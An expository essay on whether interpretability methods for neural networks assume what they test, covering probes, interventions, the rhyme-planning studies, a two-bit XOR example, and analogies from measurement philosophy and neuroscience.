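# Between neural network internals and theories about them: do interpretability methods assume what they test?

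## From activations to theories, and the description in between

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good. Because nobody sets them by hand, researchers who want to know why a network produces a certain output have to study its internals after training. Their conclusions are often theories in psychological terms, such as that a language model plans its rhymes or believes a certain statement.

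The evidence for such theories consists of lists of numbers. Someone has to translate the numbers into concepts, variables or words before they bear on a theory, and that person often has the theory in mind already. If the assumptions behind the translation include the hypothesis, the test cannot fail, so passing it is no evidence for the hypothesis.

### What there is to measure

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes numbers through a series of layers to compute a probability for each possible next token. The numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input are the model's *activations* at that layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

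Most current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing them that later researchers often take for granted. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total, called the *residual stream*, equals the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them work within a single position.

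The individual entries of this vector are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space and correspondingly adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before, but the entries would be different numbers. So researchers mostly look for *directions*. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length one, the dot product v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … is a single number, the component of h along v. That number may track something recognisable, such as how positive a film review is, even when no single entry does.

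The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The survey adds that the word "feature" is unclear, and uses it for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate. By that definition, what counts as a feature depends partly on what researchers look for.

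Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Combining concepts amounts to adding their vectors, and the intensity of a concept is the length of its vector. An activation would then look roughly like h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, with one direction v and one intensity c per concept. A weak version of the hypothesis applies this to some concepts, and a strong version applies it to all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features. Two versions may also be too few. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the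 same. For instance, stretching the space, unlike rotating it, can change the angles between directions, so a claim about angles makes sense only if stretched spaces count as different.

Looking at activations shows what they contain, which may differ from what the network uses. To find out what it uses, researchers perform an *intervention*, changing activations during a run to see what changes downstream. *Ablation* removes part of the activations, typically by setting it to zero. *Patching* copies activations from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another (the theory of causal abstraction calls this an interchange intervention). *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations.

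### One claim on three levels

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. Their theory that it plans instead rests on their conclusion that candidate words such as "rabbit" were already in place at the line break and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

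The activations for the line-break token are a long vector of unlabeled numbers at every layer. An *intermediate description* connects them to the theory. To build it, the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million units that they call features, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers while keeping most features inactive on any given input. They named a feature by inspecting texts on which it was active. They then computed which features influenced which others on this prompt, pruned the minor ones, and grouped related features by hand. They needed these steps to say that "rabbit" features were active at the line break. The *mapping* is the rule, fixed or learned, that produces such a description from activations.

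Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. This is much better evidence than activity alone, though it bears more directly on what the features can do than on what they normally do. The researchers also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The experiments relied on the mapping too, because without the intermediate description there would have been nothing to suppress under the name "rabbit features".

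It is hard to see how anyone could get from activations to a theory without a description in between, because a vector by itself is neither a plan nor a failure to plan. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this point in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate a system's goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical or software implementation. They observe that without some interpretation, one can only call the vectors the representations and the network's run from input to output the algorithm. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

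A stricter definition of planning does not remove the difficulty either. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that a model have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce both that word and a context that fits the word. They add the second condition because being able to read a future word off the activations is little evidence of planning. For example, the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are easy to predict, even though the model does no planning. The definition is a clear improvement, but it relies on "a representation of the planned word", so somebody still has to say which activations represent which word.

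The choice of mapping can change the conclusion. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models. They trained probes, small models that predict a chosen label from activations, and found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then used patching, replacing the activation at the line break with one from a run that called for a different rhyme. This moved the output to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48 to 78%), but the effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The claim that "the plan is at the line break" therefore holds for all three models if it means that the rhyme can be decoded there, but only for Gemma if it means that the model uses that information.

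Patching a whole vector requires the least intermediate description, because nobody has to say which direction represents the rhyme. Some description remains, since the researchers chose the position and layer and sorted the outputs into rhyme families. Whether the result can be attributed to rhyme also depends on what else differed between the two prompts.

The same distinction applies to claims about belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found an approximately linear direction for truth in activation space, and that others made models more truthful by intervening along it. "Truth" here is the name of a direction and belongs to the middle level. The claim that a model with such a direction believes anything is a further theory.

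The trouble can also affect researchers who do not start from a concept. Sharkey and colleagues contrast looking for components that fill given roles with reverse engineering, which takes the network apart first and then asks what the parts do. Reverse engineering leaves more room for surprise, but Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that it has assumptions too, because someone decides which parts to analyse, at what level of abstraction and under which conditions, and a human observer interprets the results. Such assumptions are unavoidable and most are harmless, but they are a problem when they determine the answer to the question being tested.

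### How a hypothesis gets into its own test

A test is *circular* when its mapping would have returned the favourable result even if the hypothesis were false. The hypothesis may still be true, but the result gives no reason to think so. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives a similar definition, calling an analysis circular if it tests a model in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts the model because of that test. Philosophers of science have their own accounts of the older question of when a measurement may legitimately rely on theory.

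Theory enters a description most easily through labels. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treated the names as achievements. He called such names wishful mnemonics, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds them throughout present-day AI. In a mild case from the rhyme experiments, Lindsey and colleagues call their "green" feature a planning feature, but they also report that it is active on the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. Those contexts support the label "green" but not "planned word", which already contains the theory and which only the interventions could justify. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, interpretability lacks true concept labels, so researchers usually have nothing to check a label against and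 risk projecting human concepts onto alien structure.

Selecting data can cause the same problem even without loaded words. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, analyzed brain scans of people judging pictures. They selected the small volumes of tissue that responded differently between conditions, then tried to decode from those volumes which judgment a person was making and what kind of object was in the picture. Accuracy was above 90%, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. The decoder's training and test sets were separate, but the selection had used both. When they made the selection on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance.

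Selecting features by a relevant property is not always a mistake. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. They counted a feature as a "planning feature" if it promoted "accountant", or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. They then tested whether these features affect the choice between "a" and "an", which the selection rule does not mention. Finding only that the features relate to accountants would have been uninformative, because the rule selects for that. Where the model had failed, boosting the planning features made "an" much more likely, and boosting random features did not.

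A third danger lies in the power of the mapping, which may do the work that the researcher credits to the network. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case. Engineers take a finished image-recognition network, leave it unchanged, and train a language model on top of it to write captions. Formally the language model is a probe, and it succeeds, but nobody would conclude that the image network knew how to write English. The problem arises with very small descriptions as well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one number z between 0 and 1, read as a degree of belief, accounts for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. With no limit on the functions that link z to the answers, they warn, one number can encode any behaviour whatever. (The first decimal could store the answer to prompt one, the second the answer to prompt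 two, and so on.) They therefore allow only simple links. For a yes-or-no decision j the rule is

logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

so that the chance of a "yes" can only rise steadily or fall steadily with z. Under this restriction the theory can fail. It predicts the answers of highly capable models well and those of weaker models much less well.

Finally, the measure and the criterion of success can come from the same source. Lindsey and colleagues derive a graph of influences among features, suppress some of the features, and check whether others change as the graph predicts. But their technique holds activations at preset values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects for features before that layer are bound to match the graph. They acknowledge this, call the validation trivial in such cases, and put most weight on the model's actual output.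 They are right to, since anyone can see whether a line ends in "green". Somebody still has to decide which outputs count as successes. One of the "rabbit" lines among their examples of success ends in "hare", though the poem may be included because the "green" injection worked.

Circularity comes in degrees. A favourable result E multiplies the odds on a hypothesis H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). If E was certain whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and E is no evidence for H. If E had an even chance of occurring with H false, the odds can at most double, which is weak evidence. In the brain-scan example, the faulty analysis reported over 90% accuracy for both the kind of judgment and the kind of object. With independent selection on the same data, accuracy dropped to chance for the kind of judgment, but only to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. Kriegeskorte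 and colleagues also found at least one analysis with this fault in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008, but they did not think that all of those papers were wrong in their main claims.

Researchers usually guard against selection by testing on new data, because a pattern that was only noise will not appear again. New data helps much less with a loaded label or an overpowered mapping, which will produce the same favourable result on new inputs as on old ones. Rubinov similarly distinguishes circular analyses of noise, whose findings do not replicate, from circular analyses of knowledge, which present something already known as a discovery.

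### A network with two bits

These questions are hard to judge in large models because nobody knows what is going on inside them. A very small network avoids this problem. It receives two bits, a and b. Its hidden layer has two units that copy them, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b. Its output is h₁, which equals a.

| a | b | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output | Does a differ from b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
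| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | no |

The last column is the function known as exclusive or, or XOR. Does the network represent it?

One can argue yes, because the hidden layer determines whether the bits differ for every input, since h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ equals 1 exactly when they do. We could even describe the hidden layer as holding the pair "a, and whether a differs from b" without losing any information, because those two values determine b. But one can also argue no, because no step in the network compares the bits, and the output stays the same whatever b is. Given a choice of mapping, a probe or an intervention would each return an answer. Two people who disagree about this network agree on every weight and activation, so their dispute can only be about which mappings to allow.

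## When a measurement may rely on the theory it tests

The two people who disagree about the two-bit network need a rule for which mappings to allow. They cannot ban all mappings that rely on theory, because that would also rule out most measurement in physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, a reading on a dial is a fact about the instrument. Inferring a fact about the object from that reading requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. For instance, measuring a length precisely requires correcting for the expansion of the measuring rod with temperature, using an equation from the theory of heat.

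Sometimes the assumption is the claim being tested. Suppose an experimenter tests whether objects expand when heated, and measures their temperature with a mercury thermometer. The thermometer works only because mercury expands when heated. Allan Franklin and colleagues concluded in 1989 that this circularity is harmless. The experimenter can check the mercury thermometer against one that works on another principle, such as a gas thermometer that holds the gas at constant volume and measures its pressure.

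Whole theories are harder to test in this way. The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the example of Dalton's law, which states that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight. Some of the best measurements of the time conflicted with the law, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was right. Kuhn concluded that measurements can test a theory only against a rival.

### Glymour's condition

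In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a way to tell harmless circularity from vicious circularity. Scientists may use a theory, including the hypothesis under test, to process their data, as long as they could have obtained other data that, processed in the same way, would have counted against the hypothesis. Glymour called this bootstrap testing.

Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrate how a measurement can rely on the theory it tests with the gas law PV = KT, where we can measure the pressure P, the volume V and the temperature T, but not the constant K. Suppose a sample of gas has P = 1, V = 24 and T = 300. If the law is true, K = PV/T = 0.08. Putting this value back into the law with the same readings would not test it, because any readings would pass. A second set of readings from the same sample can test the law.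 If P = 2, V = 12 and T = 300, K is again 0.08 and the law passes. If V had been 15, K would have been 0.10 and the law would have failed. Both calculations of K assume the law, but that assumption does not force them to agree.

Earman and Salmon add that using a hypothesis in its own test can lead to unwanted results, and that here it may be unnecessary. (One can compare PV/T on the two occasions without mentioning the law.) More often, different parts of a theory help to test each other. Van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, constructs a small theory with three measurable quantities, A, B and C, and three hidden ones, x, u and z:

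A = x + u
B = u − z
C = x + z

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − B = x + z, which makes the third equation testable. If A is 3 and B is 4, x + z must be −1. Measuring C = −1 then supports the third equation and measuring C = 1 refutes it, though nobody learns x or z separately. Without the first equation, neither of the other two could be tested. Van Fraassen also repeats Glymour's example that seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm each of Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion only by using the other.

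By Glymour's standard, interpretability researchers may assume that a model encodes concepts as directions, use that assumption to extract a direction, and count the result as evidence for it, as long as some possible activations would have made the procedure fail.

### Tests that can fail for the wrong reason

Glymour's condition turned out to be too easy to satisfy. Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, imagines a theory that contains two unrelated claims, that all ravens are black and that everything is God. Together they imply that a thing is God if and only if it is either black or not a raven. If we use this implication to interpret the data, a black raven counts as an instance of God, and a white raven would have counted as something that is not God. The test could have failed, so it satisfies the condition, but a raven's colour is not evidence about pantheism.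 Christensen constructs a similar test of Kepler's third law from observations of a single planet, even though the law compares the orbits of different planets.

In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, Glymour (1983) conceded that these examples made the formal account untenable, but thought the fault lay in its details, since one further principle eliminated all the examples. Roughly, the calculation must constrain the quantities in the hypothesis independently of any constraint the hypothesis itself places on them.

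Christensen (1990), in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, replied with examples that satisfy the new principle too. In one, someone believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life, that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda, and that anyone who wears a sudra, a religious undershirt, is a Zoroastrian. The first two beliefs imply that all and only those who pray to Ahura Mazda will have eternal life. A neighbour in a sudra then prays to Ahura Mazda. The sudra shows that the neighbour is a Zoroastrian, the prayer "shows" that the neighbour will have eternal life, and the first belief, the hypothesis being tested, has a confirming instance. A person in a sudra who did not pray would have been a counterexample, but would only show that one of the two ways of recognising Zoroastrians is unreliable. Christensen adds that another neighbour, who thinks that Zoroastrians are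 the only people who will *not* have eternal life, could claim the same observation as support.

A stricter formal rule may not be enough, because Christensen describes a reasonable test with exactly the same logical form as the prayer example. An anthropologist believes that all and only the tribes of a certain group spoke a certain language. One kind of script identifies the language and one kind of dwelling identifies the group, so finding the two together supports the hypothesis. The anthropologist believes in the link between dwellings and the group independently of the hypothesis, whereas nobody would link prayer to eternal life without already accepting the hypothesis. Some philosophers continued to defend bootstrapping. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) adds a condition based on Glymour's remarks about varied evidence and argues that this avoids the counterexamples.

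Whether or not the formal account is right, Christensen's examples show that a test must be able to fail because the hypothesis is false, not just for some other reason. In the two-bit network, the formula that reads XOR off the hidden layer would have given wrong answers if the layer had not kept b, so the test could have failed. But that failure would have shown that a bit was missing, which has little to do with whether the network compares the bits.

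### Thermometers without a temperature scale

Checking one instrument against another requires an instrument that is already trusted, and the first people to make thermometers had none. To infer temperature from the volume of a liquid, they needed to know how the volume depends on temperature, but to find that out they would have had to measure temperature. NYU's course notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, call this the problem of nomic measurement. It was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26.

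In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometer liquids. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared each thermometer's reading with the calculated temperature of the mixture. On a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated value was 40, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc was delighted with mercury, but his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected in 1808 that until someone had settled this, mixing water was of little use for finding the true temperature.

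Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that hardly depended on any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, Regnault reasoned, all thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers did not. Where an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made of a different glass, read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. (Regnault's air thermometer actually had a mercury thermometer inside it, to correct for the air in its thin tubes. This did little harm, because the correction was small and Regnault was checking the final readings.)

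Regnault's test assumes little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time, and mercury thermometers failed it. Passing the test is less informative, because a set of thermometers all stuck at 50 would pass. Two types of thermometer might also each pass but disagree with each other, and the test could not show which was right. Similarly, if two researchers train the same kind of probe on a model and find the same direction, their agreement suggests that the result is not just noise, but any bias that the probes share would also make them agree.

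Chang's broader answer is that nobody had to solve the whole problem at once. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold, good enough to build crude instruments. They then used the instruments to correct that sense in some cases and to develop more precise theories, which led to better instruments. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the process as circular but not viciously so, since each round can correct assumptions made in the last, though nothing guarantees that it will.

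### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins is more pessimistic. In 1972 he began fieldwork among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. They needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But to know whether a detector was good, they had to know whether it gave the correct result, which depended on whether there were waves to detect. Collins later named this circularity the experimenters' regress, which Franklin (1999) summarizes in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. Repeating the experiment does not solve the problem by itself because, as Collins (2016) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, one could not tell whether the people who repeated it had done so adequately.

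The natural way out is to calibrate the detector by feeding it a signal of known strength. Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, accepted a calibration with electrostatic pulses. Collins remarks on a Cardiff University page about the episode that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused the calibration. Calibration settles an argument only if both sides agree that the substitute signal is enough like the real one.

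Interpretability researchers can easily end up in the same position. When a probe fails to find a concept, the model may lack the concept or the probe may not be good enough, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone. But unlike Weber, they can build a network that contains a known mechanism, or one that certainly lacks it, and check whether their method finds the mechanism. A sceptic can still question whether the artificial network is enough like the real one.

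### Selection and labels in brain research

Neuroscientists call it *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", when someone uses the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' example, random numbers seemed to reveal what people were thinking about. Suppose the responses of 1,000 units in a network to true and false sentences differ only by noise, and we measure each difference in standard deviations. By chance, about 23 units will score above 2, with an average of about 2.4. If we select those units and report that average, they will seem to respond much more strongly to true sentences. On new sentences, their average will be close to zero.

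Double dipping is less obvious when researchers use a measurement to group their data rather than to select the strongest results. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* describes researchers who find no overall change in some neurons' activity after a treatment, then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and discover that the quiet ones became more active. But neurons that were quiet partly by chance will tend to be more active the next time anyway. Double dipping can also be unintentional. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they no longer know which came first. Most interpretability research is exploratory too, so the same could easily happen there.

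Rubinov estimates that over a decade, more than three thousand network neuroscience studies presented existing knowledge as discovery. New data would not have helped these studies. The proposed remedy is to build existing knowledge into a benchmark model and test whether the new finding goes beyond it.

In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack drew attention to another error. *Reverse inference* is concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is engaged in a certain mental process, because earlier studies found the region active during that process. To judge such an inference, one also has to know how often the region is active without the process. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve language and 40% of tasks that do not. Activity then doubles the odds that a task involves language. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 67%, but one of 10% to only 18%.

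Researchers can make the same mistake when they call something a deception feature because it is active on 80% of the lies in a dataset. The feature may also be active on 40% of honest statements, and collecting more lies would not reveal this. The inference is weak but not circular. It becomes circular if the researcher counts the feature's activity as proof that the model was being deceptive, and then uses those cases to show how well the feature detects deception.

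### Discovered explanations and useful surrogates

We need to know what an intermediate description is before we can say what would make it wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations, and that researchers can extract it. Because two different algorithms can give the same outputs, they require more of an explanation than correct predictions. In their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

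This gives researchers a claim that could turn out to be false, which is an advantage, but they still need a mapping between the explanation and the activations. If an explanation has a step called "choose a rhyme" and the activations are a few thousand numbers, somebody has to say what would count as a match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this decision relies on theory. They point out that even using a sparse autoencoder commits researchers to the theory that features are linear and rarely active. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They also think the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs and for what purpose.

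Pragmatists regard a description as a surrogate that people can reason about when the network itself is too complicated. They judge it by whether it helps people predict, repair or control the network. A subway map, for example, gets most distances wrong but is still useful for changing trains. Some philosophers think about physical measurement in a similar way. Paul Teller argues that a quantity such as the speed of sound in air has no exact value in reality, because the phrase doesn't specify the air's composition, temperature and pressure, which vary. Teller thinks it is still useful to talk as if the quantity had an exact value.

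For a realist, a test of a description is circular if the description would have passed even if the network worked in some other way. Pragmatists claim only that a description is useful, not that it captures the network's real mechanism, but a test of usefulness can be circular too. If people judge a description by how well it accounts for the examples they built it from, or by how much sense it makes to them, a useless description might do as well as a useful one.

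For the two-bit network, a realist would ask whether any step compares the bits, while a pragmatist would ask what someone expects to follow from saying that the network represents XOR. That person would be right to expect that another layer could compute XOR from the hidden units, but wrong to expect that changing b will change the output.

In both cases, it must be possible for the claim to be false, and the test must be sensitive to that possibility. We should therefore ask of any method what result its mapping would have returned if the hypothesis were false. For the theory that a model plans its rhymes, we need to find out what the same method would have shown at the line break of a model that improvises them.

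## Probes: does the readout find the concept or compute it?

Researchers can sometimes work out by hand what a probe would have shown if the hypothesis were false. A probe is also a model that learns, so it may learn to compute the label from activations that contain only the information needed to compute it. It could then succeed even if the network doesn't represent what the label stands for, although researchers usually treat success as a sign that it does.

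### Training and scoring

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. They run it on thousands of sentences in which linguists have labeled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and record the activation vector h for each word at one layer. Keeping the model fixed, they then train a probe to predict the labels from the vectors and test it on other sentences.

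A *linear probe* gives each label a score, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and picks the label with the highest score. An *MLP probe* adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can combine the entries in more complicated ways. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its accuracy, but when there are only two labels, many prefer the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

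### XOR in the two-bit network

The two-bit network copies its inputs into the hidden layer, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and then outputs a. A linear probe for XOR answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To get all four inputs right, it would have to satisfy

c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0, w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + c must be positive too, which contradicts the last condition. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. For example, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −0.5 gives a wrong answer only when both bits are 1.

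An MLP probe with two hidden units, g₁ = max(0, a + b) and g₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), classifies all four cases correctly if its output is g₁ − 2g₂.

| a | b | g₁ | g₂ | Probe's answer, g₁ − 2g₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's own units compare the bits, so it would have scored four out of four whether or not the network compared them too. The result is therefore circular as a test of whether the network computes XOR. It shows only that the layer has kept both bits.

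Using only linear probes does not solve the whole problem. A linear probe can predict b perfectly by reading h₂, even though b has no effect on the output. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because another concept in an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal.

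### Separating the probe's work from the network's

In 2019 researchers largely disagreed on how to choose a probe. Some used linear probes to find easily accessible information, while others used MLPs because a network might encode useful properties non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also testing each probe on a *control task*, with labels that the network cannot have learned. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

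They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse a conclusion about the network. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4.

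Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that it was a mistake to handicap the probe. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also objected that selectivity punishes memorisation, although memory is a large part of knowing a language.

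Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and it loses none if no two sentences produce the same activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. (Likewise, the hidden layer and the input of the two-bit network both contain complete information about XOR.) A perfect probe would therefore return the same amount of information for every such network, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that it would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. They concluded that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but left others to define ease of extraction.

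Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a definition. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Alice also has to send the probe:

total length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. In another version, Alice never sends the probe. Both of them train the same one on the labels sent so far, starting with 0.1% of the data, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. Either way, the message is short when a simple rule links activations to labels.

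Description length did better than accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%, but the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking eight times and description length never did. Description length also distinguished trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy. But it depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, such as the type of probe and how to train it. A short message also doesn't mean that the network, rather than the probe, computes the concept, since the XOR probe needs only two hidden units and would take few bits to send.

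In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead tested how removing information about a property affects BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed from BERT's activations the directions that the probe used. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with its 94% accuracy before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

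| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

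The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words no worse without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. But six is a small sample, and the experiment covers only the activations that feed the final word prediction, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random does nearly as much damage.

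On the two-bit network, this method gives the right answer about b, since deleting h₂ leaves the output unchanged. For XOR, a linear probe can get three of the four inputs right from the sum of the two units, and once that direction is deleted, it can do equally well from their difference. Removing XOR therefore requires deleting the whole layer, which ruins the output and wrongly suggests that the network uses XOR. The random control prevents this mistake, because deleting two random directions does the same damage.

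### Why nobody settled how complex a probe should be

These methods suit different questions. The most powerful probe is best for testing whether information has survived up to a given layer. To find out what the rest of the network could easily use, one should restrict the probe to computations the rest of the network can perform. This is not a reason to choose linear probes in particular, because the later layers are not linear. Elazar and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by measuring whether the network uses the information, but they still have to choose a kind of probe to decide when the information has been removed.

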